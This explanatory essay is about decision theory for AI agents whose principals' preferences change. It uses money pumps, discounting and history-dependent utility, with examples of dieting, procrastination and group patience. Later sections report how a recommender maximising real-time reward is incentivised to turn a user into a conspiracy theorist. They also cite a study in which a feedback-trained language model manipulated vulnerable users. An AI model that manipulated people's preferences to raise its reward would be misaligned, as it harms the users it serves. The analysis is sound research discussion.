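# Utility over whole histories for agents serving people whose preferences change

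## The problem of serving someone whose preferences change

Many agents act on somebody else's behalf: a lawyer for a client, a trustee for a beneficiary, a software assistant for its user. Economists call the person being served the principal. The usual instruction to such an agent is to do what the principal wants, which becomes ambiguous when the principal wants one thing on Monday and the opposite on Tuesday. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on people's preferences, have mostly modelled those preferences with one unchanging function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) call this unrealistic in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* and give an example. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and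 order fast food.

An assistant that always serves Alice's current preference obeys her both times. In any single exchange, this is deference. Over several days, though, the assistant can spend money on Monday to hinder what it will do on Tuesday, then spend more on Tuesday to undo Monday's work. One proposed fix is to give the assistant a single, unchanging utility function that scores the whole course of events, including the facts about what Alice wants at each time. Judging this fix requires some vocabulary from decision theory.

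### Preferences, utility and the four axioms

A preference ranks one thing above another. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. When the outcome is uncertain, the agent calculates the expected utility by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results. If a salad has a utility of 10 and a burger has a utility of 0, an order with a 70 per cent chance of bringing the salad and a 30 per cent chance of bringing the burger has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

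A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which Levine (2026) presents for mathematicians in *Math for AI Safety*, justifies treating preferences as numbers. It concerns lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, and assumes four axioms. Completeness requires that, given any two lotteries, the agent ranks one above the other or counts them as equally good. Transitivity requires that if salad is at least as good as soup, and soup at least as good as a burger, then salad is at least as good as a burger. Continuity requires that very small changes in probability don't reverse a strict preference, so an agent that prefers salad to soup still prefers it when the salad carries some sufficiently small risk of turning out to be a burger. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one the agent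 prefers. If it prefers salad to a burger, it also prefers "salad on heads, soup on tails" to "burger on heads, soup on tails".

An agent whose preferences meet all four conditions behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function u. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, so the 10 and the 0 above could equally have been 50 and 30. Writers on AI call such conditions coherence requirements.

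The theorem takes the list of outcomes as given, so an outcome could be a dinner, a bank balance or, in Levine's example, a complete trajectory of everything that happens. The proposed repair depends entirely on the freedom to choose what counts as an outcome.

### Money pumps and plans that hold

The traditional argument for satisfying the axioms is that agents who don't can lose money for nothing. Gustafsson retells the oldest version in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). An academic who has been offered a full professorship at $5,000 prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays more. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant post because it is more prestigious, and he prefers the original full professorship to the associate post for the same reason. A dean charges him $20 for each swap. After three swaps he has his original offer back and is $60 poorer,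 and the dean can repeat the cycle. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that leaves the agent worse off for certain.

If the academic had foreseen that the last swap would follow the second, he would have stopped after the first and escaped the money pump. Gustafsson therefore builds a pump that works on agents with foresight. Suppose the agent holds A and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The exploiter first asks for a small payment to let the agent keep A and to make no more offers. If the agent refuses, the exploiter will offer B for A, and if it refuses that too, C for A. The agent knows it would take C at the last stage, so it treats the middle offer as a choice between B and C, and would take B. The first offer is therefore a choice between A minus a small payment and B. The agent pays because it predicts its own later choices, even though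 it could have kept A for free by turning down every offer.

These arguments have limits. Gustafsson's argument for continuity uses only something close to a money pump, and an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid being money-pumped by never accepting anything it ranks below an option it earlier turned down. But the case against cyclic preferences is strong enough to explain why a sure loss counts as a warning sign.

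Unlike Gustafsson's agents, which all keep the same preferences throughout, Alice's assistant changes its preferences and is not dynamically consistent. An agent is dynamically consistent if the plan it judges best at the start is still the one it judges best at each later point it reaches. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, give a small example of the failure. An agent values a sum of money t days away at 1/(1+t) of its face value. On Tuesday it will have to choose between 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday, the 16 is worth 16/2 = 8 to it and the 30 is worth 30/3 = 10, so it plans to wait. On Tuesday, the 16 is worth 16 and the 30 is worth 30/2 = 15, so it takes the 16, although nothing has changed except the day.

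That agent has a complete and transitive ranking at each moment. Miller and Yampolskiy conclude that it is rational as economists use the word, which seems right. The four axioms, applied one day at a time, therefore don't guarantee dynamic consistency. Miller and Yampolskiy add that an AI that takes its preferences from people may also inherit this inconsistency.

### Alice's diet as a money pump

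We can use numbers to show the cost in the diet example. Suppose that on Monday Alice values a salad on Tuesday evening at 10 and a burger at 0, and that by Tuesday these values have swapped. A dollar is worth 1 on either day. Alice will order the burger herself unless the ordering app is locked. The assistant can lock the app on Monday for $2 and unlock it on Tuesday for another $2.

| What the assistant does | Fees | Dinner | Value by Monday's preference | Value by Tuesday's preference |
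|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the app open | $0 | Burger | 0 | 10 |
| Locks it and keeps it locked | $2 | Salad | 8 | −2 |
| Locks it, then unlocks it | $4 | Burger | −4 | 6 |

The first assistant treats each choice as the only one it will ever make. On Monday it compares 8 with 0 and pays for the lock. On Tuesday it compares 6 with −2 and pays to remove the lock. Alice eats the burger she would have eaten anyway and is $4 poorer. Leaving the app alone would have been better by both Monday's preference and Tuesday's.

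Foresight fixes this version of the problem, but not every version. An assistant that predicts on Monday that it will pay to unlock the app on Tuesday sees that the lock would achieve nothing, so it leaves the app open. Suppose instead that the assistant itself places all of Alice's orders, so that it could refuse the burger on Tuesday without paying anything, and that the unlocking fee rises to $12. Now the lock would hold, because on Tuesday a burger worth 10 does not justify paying 12. On Monday the assistant predicts that it will give in and order the burger if the app is open, so it pays $2 for the lock, and Alice has her salad. But the assistant could have ordered the salad without paying for the lock, and both days' preferences rank that outcome higher. The assistant has paid to protect Monday's plan from itself, much as Gustafsson's far-sighted agent pays at the opening offer.

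Miller and Yampolskiy write that an agent that knows it will change its mind has a motive to constrain its later self, and they suggest it might do so by cutting that self's resources, information or even intelligence. In Alice's case, the later self is the one that serves her on Tuesday, so an assistant that constrains it works against her.

The loss may not show that anyone has been irrational. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, discusses a simpler case, in which you pay a nickel to swap your banana for an apple and another nickel to swap back. This looks foolish, but it is hard to name a requirement you broke at either moment, and philosophers disagree on whether rationality makes demands across time or only at a time. One defence of agents who lose in this way compares their earlier and later selves to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which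 two people each choose sensibly but end up with a result they both like less than another they could have reached together. Gustafsson replies that the comparison fails for his own agents because they have the same preferences at every stage. A critic of Alice's assistant cannot give that reply, because the assistant's preferences really do differ between the two days. I would therefore not rely much on the charge of irrationality. The practical complaint still holds, because both fees come out of Alice's account and nobody would choose to build an assistant that spends her money this way.

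### What a utility function can score

The proposal changes what the assistant's utility function is about, and three choices are common.

A utility function over final states depends only on how things stand at the end, such as what Alice has eaten and how much is left in her account by Tuesday night. Two histories that end in the same state get the same score, whatever she asked for along the way.

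Reinforcement learning trains an agent through numerical feedback. The agent usually receives a reward at each step and tries to maximize the expected total. In the standard version the reward is Markov, meaning it depends only on the current state and action. Adding up such rewards works for counting Alice's good dinners over ten evenings, but the reward for tonight's burger cannot be reduced for breaking a request she made last week unless the current state records that request.

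A history-dependent utility function scores the whole sequence of events and need not reduce to either of the other two. For example, it could give a burger 10 points in general but −10 if Alice asked within the past week to be refused one. Carroll and colleagues write such a function as U(ξ). The history ξ (xi) lists the state of the world, the agent's action and the principal's cognitive state θ (theta) at every step. They define the cognitive state as anything in the person that affects how they evaluate the agent's actions, so it covers beliefs and moods as well as preferences in the narrow sense.

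Sums of rewards are a special case of U(ξ), since U(ξ) can simply add up the rewards along a history. Carroll and colleagues prove that any U(ξ) can also be turned into a sum of rewards that makes the same policies, or rules for choosing actions, optimal. To do this, the designer enlarges the state to include everything that has happened so far, then sets the reward to zero at every step until the end, when it equals U(ξ). Whether a reward counts as Markov therefore depends partly on how much the designer includes in the state.

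### The proposal and the two questions

The entry for θ lets a fixed function handle a person whose preferences change. When Alice wants a burger on Tuesday, it is still true that she wanted none on Monday. Similarly, an executor's duty to carry out the last valid will stays the same however often the client rewrites the will, because the duty includes taking those rewrites into account.

The proposal is to give the agent one utility function over complete histories, which record the principal's attitudes at each time. The agent would maximise the expected value of that same function at every decision, even after Alice changes her mind, because the change is part of the history.

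Two such functions for Alice's first set of prices show what this achieves. Both give 10 for the right dinner and subtract the fees. The first counts a dinner as right if it is what Alice wanted on Monday, so the assistant locks the app for a score of 8 and leaves it locked on Tuesday, because unlocking it would lower the score to −4. The second counts a dinner as right if it is what Alice wants when she eats it, so the assistant never touches the app and scores 10. Neither assistant pays twice, but the first blocks the burger and the second allows it, and the proposal can't settle which assistant is better. Carroll and colleagues note more generally that once someone has chosen U(ξ), a problem with changing rewards can always be rewritten as one with a fixed reward, but the rewriting doesn't help anyone choose U(ξ). The choice is also risky, because an assistant scored on Alice's later satisfaction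 may find it easier to soothe her worries about her health than to help her eat well.

The first question to ask whenever someone tries this repair is whether it makes the agent dynamically consistent. In Alice's case it does, essentially because the assistant scores the rest of its plan on Tuesday with the same function it used on Monday. But the repair doesn't make Alice consistent. She still wants a salad on Monday and a burger on Tuesday, no dinner satisfies her on both days, and a gym can still use her as a money pump by selling her a membership on Monday and charging her to cancel it on Tuesday.

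The other question is whether the utility function still rules out any behaviour. Each of Alice's two functions does, since both give a low score to paying for the lock and then for its removal. But suppose all we know is that the assistant maximises some function of the history. That function could give 100 points to the history in which the assistant locks the app, unlocks it and watches Alice eat her burger, and then paying twice would be the best thing the assistant could do. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, by the research group AI Impacts, states the general point: whatever an agent does, some utility function ranks that history above all others. AI Impacts gives the example of travellers who pay an airline to take them away and bring them back to where they started. They don't feel cheated, because they care about what happened in between.

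This is the vacuity objection, that coherence forbids nothing if utility may depend on histories without restriction. Defenders of money-pump arguments face it too. Gustafsson accepts that any sequence of choices could pass as rational if there were no limit on how finely outcomes may be described, so he restricts which differences between outcomes may count. To apply a similar restriction to Alice's assistant, we would need a reason why her wishes on Monday and Tuesday may affect the score but the mere fact of having locked and unlocked an app may not.

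## A principal who keeps putting off work

Alice's assistant got into trouble because she wanted one dinner on Monday and another on Tuesday. A procrastinator wants the same thing every morning, a day off today and steady work from tomorrow, so an assistant that obeys her every morning gives her nothing but days off. Under fairly mild assumptions, a fixed utility function over histories provably prevents this, but it has a drawback for the person she will be later.

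### Why a planner abandons a good plan

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagines someone who has a fixed stock of goods to use up over some period and picks the schedule that looks best today. This person discounts the future, valuing a pleasure less the longer he has to wait for it. Will he keep to the schedule if he is free to reconsider it and nothing unexpected happens?

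That depends on the kind of discounting. Strotz might give extra weight to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and that weight stays the same as the date approaches. Or he might give the champagne little weight in March because September is far off, and then the weight grows over the summer. Weights that depend on how far off a date is change as time passes, so they can overturn a plan.

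Strotz proves that every plan stays intact only when the discounting is exponential, meaning that each extra day of waiting multiplies the value by the same factor k. Miller and Yampolskiy's agent could have 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday. With exponential discounting, it would compare 16k with 30k² on Monday and 16 with 30k on Tuesday. Dividing both Monday figures by k gives Tuesday's, so its preference would stay the same. But that agent divides a sum t days away by 1+t. On Monday, it values a dollar on Wednesday at two thirds of a dollar on Tuesday, but by Tuesday it values it at only half. Since 16/30 lies between a half and two thirds, the agent plans on Monday to wait for the 30, then takes the 16 on Tuesday.

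Strotz describes three ways to live with such preferences. One is to make a new plan each day and never notice the pattern. The person then keeps putting off unpleasant tasks until tomorrow, which Strotz calls the mañana effect. Another is to bind oneself in advance, even at a cost. Strotz mentions savings clubs with poor returns, and his own choice to take a nine-month salary in twelve instalments although he could have used the interest. He thinks people would bind themselves more often if they were surer of their future tastes and opportunities. The third, which he calls consistent planning, is to rule out every plan one knows one would break and choose the best of the rest.

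The same preferences can therefore produce quite different behaviour. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) points out that there are several ways to model an agent that discounts non-exponentially, so anyone who tries to infer what people want from what they do has to choose one.

The naive response can go very badly. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes an agent that cares only about the present step and the next one. At each step it can collect a reward or wait, and the reward grows as it waits, from 2/3 at the second step to 3/4 at the third and so on. The agent always prefers to collect one step later, so it waits forever and earns nothing.

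Strotz's theorem that only exponential discounters are consistent covers only agents whose weights depend on how far away a date is. Lattimore and Hutter let an agent use a different list of weights at each age, and prove that it is consistent in every environment exactly when each later list is a multiple of the first for the dates still to come. An agent that cares equally about every day up to a fixed retirement date meets this condition, but one that always looks two steps ahead does not. Miller and Yampolskiy's agent would meet it if it kept Monday's weights, a half for Tuesday and a third for Wednesday. On Tuesday it would still count the 16 as 8 and the 30 as 10, so it would wait for the 30.

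### Why a fixed function keeps to its plan

Keeping Monday's weights is a special case of the proposed repair, and the general case has a short proof. As before, U(ξ) is the score of a complete history ξ. A policy π specifies an action for every possible partial history, which is everything that has happened so far. For simplicity, we assume there are finitely many histories.

At the start, the agent values a policy at

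V(π) = Σ P(ξ | π) × U(ξ),

which is the expected score over all complete histories. Once a partial history h has happened, the agent conditions its beliefs on h, so it values the policy at

V(π | h) = Σ P(ξ | h, π) × U(ξ).

Let π* be a policy with the highest value at the start, and let h be any partial history that π* reaches with probability p > 0.

1. Every complete history either passes through h or misses it. The histories through h contribute p × V(π* | h) to the value at the start, by the definition of conditional probability. Call the contribution of the others R. Then V(π*) = p × V(π* | h) + R.
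2. Suppose the agent reaches h and finds that another policy σ now looks better, so that V(σ | h) > V(π* | h).
3. Build a patched policy π′ that copies π* everywhere except at h and after it, where it copies σ.
4. The patched policy acts exactly like π* until h. It therefore reaches h with the same probability p, and the histories that miss h still contribute R. So V(π′) = p × V(σ | h) + R.
5. Subtracting gives V(π′) − V(π*) = p × [V(σ | h) − V(π* | h)], which is greater than zero. But then π* was not the best policy at the start, which contradicts how we chose it.

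Any improvement the agent could discover at h is one it could have included in its plan from the start. Economists use this result routinely. *Ambiguous Persuasion* (2020) notes that in standard models of persuasion, it makes no difference whether a listener decides in advance how to respond to each possible message or waits to hear one before deciding.

The proof needs several assumptions:

- The agent uses the same U at h as at the start. The principal's wishes may change in between, even through the agent's own doing, but the function that scores those changes may not. Otherwise step 5 would compare numbers from two different scales.
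- The agent weighs scores by their probabilities and adds them up. Step 1 relies on this to separate the histories that pass through h from the rest.
- The agent updates its beliefs by conditioning. This assumption is close to unavoidable: *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) restates a standard theorem that an expected-utility maximiser is dynamically consistent if and only if it can be represented as updating by Bayes' rule on some view of how its evidence arises.
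- The agent gave h a positive probability. If p is zero, the difference in step 5 is zero too, whatever σ offers. *Inertial Updating* (2023) calls it a major drawback of the standard model that dynamic consistency places no limits on beliefs after an event the agent had ruled out.
- The patched policy was available at the start, and the agent can remember enough to carry it out. An agent that sees only the current state may be unable to do one thing after h and another after a different history that leads to the same state.
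- Nobody reacts to the plan itself. If someone could read the policy and treat the agent differently because of what it would do at h, step 4 would fail.

### Work and play

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example of both the problem and the repair. An agent serves two equally weighted objectives, play and work. A day of play is worth 0.5, and the play objective discounts by a factor of 0.5 per day, so tomorrow's play counts half as much as today's. A day of work is worth 0.3, but the work objective discounts by a factor of 0.9. Each objective is consistent on its own because it discounts exponentially.

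Four schedules are enough to show what happens. Working every day from now on is worth 0.3 + 0.27 + 0.243 and so on, which adds up to 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3.00. The other totals are calculated the same way.

| Schedule | From play | From work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play one day, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play two days, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

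The best schedule is a day of play followed by work. An agent that replans each morning with the same equal weights therefore plays on the first day. The next morning it faces the same table, so it plays again. It never works, and it ends up with the worst of the four schedules, worth 1.00 instead of 3.20.

Foresight protected Alice's assistant from one of its money pumps, but it doesn't help here. Even if the agent knows that it will play every day from tomorrow, today it can add 0.5 by playing and only 0.3 by working. Neither choice changes what it will do later, so it plays. Of Strotz's three responses, only binding itself would help. By the first day's standard, a binding promise to work from tomorrow would be worth up to 3.20 − 1.00 = 2.20.

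### Why no step-by-step reward will do

A designer might hope to avoid the trouble by merging the two objectives into one ordinary reward, with one number for a day of play, another for a day of work and a single way of discounting both. Pitis proves that this is impossible. The theorem assumes that the merged preferences obey the usual axioms of expected utility, are dynamically consistent and respect unanimity, meaning that they follow the separate objectives wherever those agree. If the objectives discount at different rates, no Markov reward can represent such preferences. (Other tasks defeat Markov rewards for reasons that have nothing to do with discounting.)

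The work-and-play example shows why. Suppose play has weight a and work has weight b. Today, the agent multiplies everything play will bring from tomorrow onwards by 0.5, and everything work will bring by 0.9, so it ranks its options for tomorrow with weights in the ratio 0.5a to 0.9b. Tomorrow the state is the same as today, so a Markov agent goes back to the ratio a to b. Consistency requires the two ratios to be equal, which is possible only if a or b is zero, so the agent must either change its mind or ignore one of its objectives.

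Pitis's second theorem shows a way out, which is to let the weights depend on the history. After each step, the agent multiplies the weight of each objective by that objective's own discount factor:

new weight = old weight × discount factor.

The agent's choices depend only on the ratio between the weights, so it can rescale them at any time. In Pitis's general model the discount factors can vary with the state and the action, so the weights can depend on what has happened as well as on how many days have passed. Carroll and colleagues' method of putting the whole past into the state would also work, but here one extra number for each objective is enough.

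With this rule, the agent stops procrastinating after the first day. On that day the weights are 1 and 1, and the agent plays, as before. On the second morning the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from now on is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70, while playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68, so the agent works. Adding the 0.50 it already has from the first day gives 3.20 and 3.18, the same figures as in the original table, because the rule makes the agent keep using the first day's table.

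This repair rules out some behaviour. If work has any weight at the start, its advantage over play grows by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 each day, so the best schedule is some number of days of play followed by work for good. No choice of weights makes it optimal to work on Monday and play on Tuesday, and only an agent that gives work no weight could play forever. An unrestricted utility function over histories could reward either pattern. The vacuity objection is therefore weak here, because Pitis builds the function from two objectives given in advance and leaves only their starting weights open.

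### Groups with different amounts of patience

The argument doesn't require both objectives to belong to one person. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) consider a household of two, Constantine with a discount factor of 0.5 and Patience with 0.8, which chooses the option with the highest total discounted utility. Offered 10 units of utility each today or 15 each tomorrow, they compare 10 + 10 = 20 with 7.5 + 12 = 19.5 and take the 10. If both offers come a day later, they compare 5 + 8 = 13 with 3.75 + 9.6 = 13.35 and prefer to wait for the 15. The household is biased towards the present even though each member is consistent. Constantine's share of the total shrinks as the offers move further into the future, so Patience's preferences mostly determine their joint decisions about the distant future.

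Giving the household one average discount factor, the obvious fix, can override both members at once. Jackson and Yariv illustrate this with two people whose discount factors are 0 and 1, and a planner who uses 0.5. Suppose they can swap payments of 1, 1 and 1 over three days for 1.1, 0.4 and 1.6. The first person, who cares only about today, gains 0.1. The second, who counts all days equally, also gains 0.1. But the planner refuses the swap because it values the new payments at 1.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.7 and the old ones at 1.75.

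In the article as published in 2015, Jackson and Yariv conclude that if a group's members differ at all in their time preferences, every method of combining them that respects unanimity is either dictatorial or time-inconsistent. This looks as if it should rule out Pitis's solution. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, explain why it doesn't. They separate three properties that are easy to confuse:

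- Time consistency is another name for dynamic consistency.
- Time invariance means that the group ranks possible futures in the same way whatever the date.
- Stationarity concerns the preferences held at a single date. It means that putting the same extra day in front of two schedules never changes which one the group prefers.

Any two of stationarity, time consistency and time invariance imply the third. Constantine and Patience's household violates stationarity, as any group must if its members differ in patience and more than one of them counts. It can therefore be time-consistent or time-invariant, but not both. Jackson and Yariv assume invariance, so they find inconsistency. Millner and Heal give up invariance instead, and derive the same rule as Pitis, in which each person's weight shrinks by that person's own discount factor. They also prove that this rule is equivalent to giving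 everybody a fixed weight and counting their lifetime utility from the first day, which is a fixed utility function over histories.

I find this reply convincing, and it also changes how to read the experiments. When Jackson and Yariv asked people in a laboratory to choose for groups with mixed discount factors, three quarters were biased towards the present and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. Millner and Heal point out that each subject made one-off choices between fixed schedules. Nobody carried out the first day of a schedule and then chose again, so the experiment is evidence against stationarity but can't show whether the subjects would have kept to their plans. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) makes the related objection that the impossibility result holds everyone's weight constant and takes the stream of consumption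 as given, which removes the means by which a group might settle its conflicts over time.

The repair also takes little computation. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI agent that serves several principals with different discount factors. In its example, Alice and Bob jointly own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can each pay $1 million once to expand it and then earn $6 million each in every later year. Alice, whose discount factor is 2/3, would expand at once, while Bob, whose discount factor is 1/3, would never expand. Waiting two years and then expanding gives the highest combined discounted value, about $14.1 million, compared with $13 million for expanding immediately and $13.5 million for never expanding.

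An agent with no memory can't follow that plan, because the hotel looks the same in the third year as in the first. If it worked out the best plan afresh every year, it would wait two more years each time and never expand. Tossing a weighted coin each year does a little better, at about 13.7 million. An agent that can count the years gets the full amount. Bahmani and colleagues prove that a counter is always enough memory and that a computer can find the best plan efficiently, provided the discount factors aren't extremely close together. Finding the best plan without memory is NP-hard, which means no efficient method is known for it in general.

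### The first day decides for all the others

Bahmani and colleagues also prove that after a finite number of steps the agent follows the most patient principal's preferences and uses the others only to break ties. In the work-and-play example this happens quickly. After ten days, work's weight is 1.8^10, or about 357, times that of play. Suppose the principal asks for a day off that morning. With equal weights, she is right to ask, because a day of play followed by work is worth 3.20 and work alone is worth 3.00. But under the agent's weights, the day of play is worth less than 1/200 of the day of work it would replace, so the agent refuses this request and will refuse every later one.

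Pitis identifies this as the drawback of full consistency. The first period's preferences determine what happens in all later periods, a point Pitis credits to 1978 work by John Ferejohn and Talbot Page. This follows directly from the proof above. If the plan that was best at the start is still best at every later point, nothing the principal comes to want later can change it, except in ways the function already allowed for on the first day.

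This does the procrastinator little harm. On any later day, she would rather take one day off and then work, which is worth 3.20 to her, but the agent makes her work right away, which is worth 3.00. If the agent gave in every time she asked, she would get only 1.00. So by her preferences on any day, she does better under the first day's rule than under an agent that always obeys her. The objection is stronger when the later preferences belong to someone else, or when she has learned something about what is good for her that the function didn't account for.

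Two stories from Millner and Heal illustrate the difference. In the first, the twins Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune at 60, and a planner divides it equally. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. Ten years later, a time-invariant planner ignores the past, sees that the sisters have unequal wealth, and gives some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Most people would find that unfair, because Ada has already enjoyed her share. In the second, a country discovers an oil field that will last for generations, and the citizens alive at any time decide how much to extract. Millner and Heal think time invariance describes this case more realistically, since each new group will weigh its members' opinions afresh and earlier groups have no vote, but they don't claim that this makes it right.

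The procrastinator is more like Ada. She had her day off, and it is fair to count it. An assistant that serves a family firm for a century is closer to the oil field case, where it is much harder to justify letting the founders' discount factors determine what their great-grandchildren may do.

Pitis considers compromises that take some account of later preferences. One is to commit to a plan for a fixed number of steps and then make a new one. If the procrastinator's agent commits for a week at a time, it plays every Monday and works on the other six days. Each Monday's preferences determine that week's plan, and by the first day's standard the result is worth about 2.93, not much below 3.20.

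The other is historical discounting, in which the influence of the past on the weights fades over time. A parameter η (eta), between 0 and 1, sets the balance between consistency and later preferences. In a simple rule of this kind for work and play, the agent updates yesterday's weights each morning with the discount factors and rescales them to add up to 1. It then mixes them with equal weights, giving a share η to the updated weights and 1 − η to the equal ones. At η = 0 the past has no influence, and at η = 1 the agent follows the fully consistent rule.

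| η | Days of play before work begins | Value by the first day's standard | Play's share of the weight in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never begins | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.5 | Never begins | 1.00 | 38% |
| 0.55 | 3 | 3.06 | 35% |
| 0.75 | 2 | 3.18 | 23% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.20 | 11% |
| 1 | 1 | 3.20 | 0% |

At η = 0.75 the agent breaks its plan once and loses only 0.02, and play permanently keeps almost a quarter of the weight. But the results change abruptly around the middle of the range. At 0.55 the agent starts work after three days, and at 0.5 it never starts. A designer who didn't know the principal's discount factors fairly precisely could choose an η at which the agent never starts work.

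None of these rules settles which day's preferences ought to count. Strotz doubted that the question had a good answer. He compared a person over time to a family of brothers who take turns controlling an estate, and concluded that the economist's ideal of respecting consumers' choices has no meaning when a consumer's preferences at different dates conflict. He suggested letting people make binding commitments that take effect only after a couple of years, because a person today is probably as good a judge as anyone of how to divide things between 1960 and 1970, so long as neither date is close enough to be tempting. If we apply this to the procrastinator on a scale of days, so that a promise made on the first day takes effect two days later, she plays for two days and then works, which is worth 3.18.

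## A user who can be turned into a conspiracy theorist

The procrastinator's wishes changed as time passed, and her agent did not cause the change. But a recommender system that picks what someone watches every evening affects what that person will want to watch next month. It can raise its score by finding better videos or by changing what the viewer wants. A fixed utility function over histories will keep such an agent to its plan, but that plan may be to change the viewer's preferences.

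### A person with more than one set of ratings

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for the probability of each next state, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend it to people who change, and call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It has five parts:

- S is the set of states the world can be in.
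- Θ (capital theta) is the set of cognitive states the person can be in.
- A is the set of actions open to the agent.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ when the agent takes action a in world state s and the person is in cognitive state θ.
- R(x; θ) is the reward that the person in cognitive state θ gives to a step x, where a step consists of a state, an action and the next state.

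Since T covers θ as well as s, the agent's actions can change the person. And since every θ assigns a rating to every possible step, a person can have opinions today about how the agent should treat him after he changes.

The rewards are whatever a method for learning people's preferences would find if applied to the person in that cognitive state, so they reflect hunger, moods and false beliefs. They may also depend on how somebody asks. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites the classic finding that people favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told its death rate, and concludes that measuring a preference is itself an intervention.

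Carroll and colleagues' main example has one state of the world and two actions. The agent can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist for the next step, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Bob rates the two actions as follows.

| Who is rating | Agent does nothing | Agent shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
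| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants the agent never to show him such material, even if he comes to believe it. Converted Bob always wants to see it, even when he has stopped believing it. No policy is best by both sets of ratings, and Carroll and colleagues call such a problem normatively ambiguous. To settle it, a designer has to choose a utility function U(ξ) over histories.

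### Why converting Bob pays from the third step

One natural choice is to let Bob judge each moment as he lives through it. Under this objective, real-time reward, the agent maximises

U(ξ) = Σ R(x_t; θ_t),

where x_t is the step taken at time t and θ_t is Bob's cognitive state when the agent acts. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to collect clicks come close to this, because every click comes from the user as he is at that time.

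Suppose Bob starts in his natural state.

| Number of steps | Agent always does nothing | Agent always shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 10 + 10 = 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| 3 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |

No mixture of the two actions does better than the higher figure in each row. The first exposure contributes −100 because natural Bob hates it, but every later one contributes 100 because converted Bob enjoys it. Over H steps, conversion totals 100H − 200 and doing nothing totals 10H, so conversion gives the higher total when H is at least 3.

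Even if natural Bob rated the exposure at −1,000 rather than −100, the agent would still convert him whenever it had 13 steps or more. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for problems with two cognitive states, no element of chance and no way back once the person has changed. If the changed person can give a higher average reward in the long run than the unchanged person ever could, then with enough steps every policy that maximises real-time reward changes the person, because the initial loss happens only once while the gains keep adding up.

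This is an incentive in a precise sense. A policy influences the person if it changes the course of his cognitive states, or their probabilities, from what they would be if the agent did nothing. An objective creates an incentive to influence him if every optimal policy for that objective influences him. The agent need not intend to manipulate anyone. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) uses a looser definition, in which a system has an incentive for any behaviour that increases its reward in training. There is some evidence that training can bring out manipulation. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) describes further training a safety-trained language model to get a thumbs-up from users. The reward went up, and in rare cases the model manipulated users, including a man whose methamphetamine addiction was recorded in the system's memory.

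A defender of real-time reward could accept all this and still argue that converting Bob is right if converted Bob really does enjoy himself that much. This assumes that 100 points from converted Bob and 100 from natural Bob measure the same thing, and that both versions of Bob report honestly. Natural Bob might exaggerate his dislike to protect himself, converted Bob might exaggerate his enjoyment in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

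The agent's behavior is harder to defend in another of Carroll and colleagues' examples. One version of a person rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and the other rates them at 25 and 20. Both would rather the agent did nothing, whichever state the person is in. Over three steps, inaction earns a real-time reward of 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. An agent that maximizes this reward therefore influences the person against the wishes of both versions, because the second version rates both actions higher than the first does.

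### Judging from the start or from the end

A designer who wants to remove this incentive might score every step by Bob's first-day ratings. Under this objective, called initial reward, the agent maximises Σ R(x_t; θ_0). Bob's later views can't affect the score, so the agent seems to have no reason to change his mind. If he starts in his natural state, the agent leaves him alone, because inaction scores 10 at every step and exposure scores −100.

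But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the agent first meets him, the agent shows him conspiracy theories forever. If some accident returned him to his natural state, the agent would convert him again over his objections. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob every few months what he wants may not help, since a locked-in Bob would repeat his old request. They see the same danger in a therapy chatbot trained on what a user named Charlie wanted at the start. If Charlie endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought then, the chatbot may keep encouraging them when he might otherwise have begun to question them.

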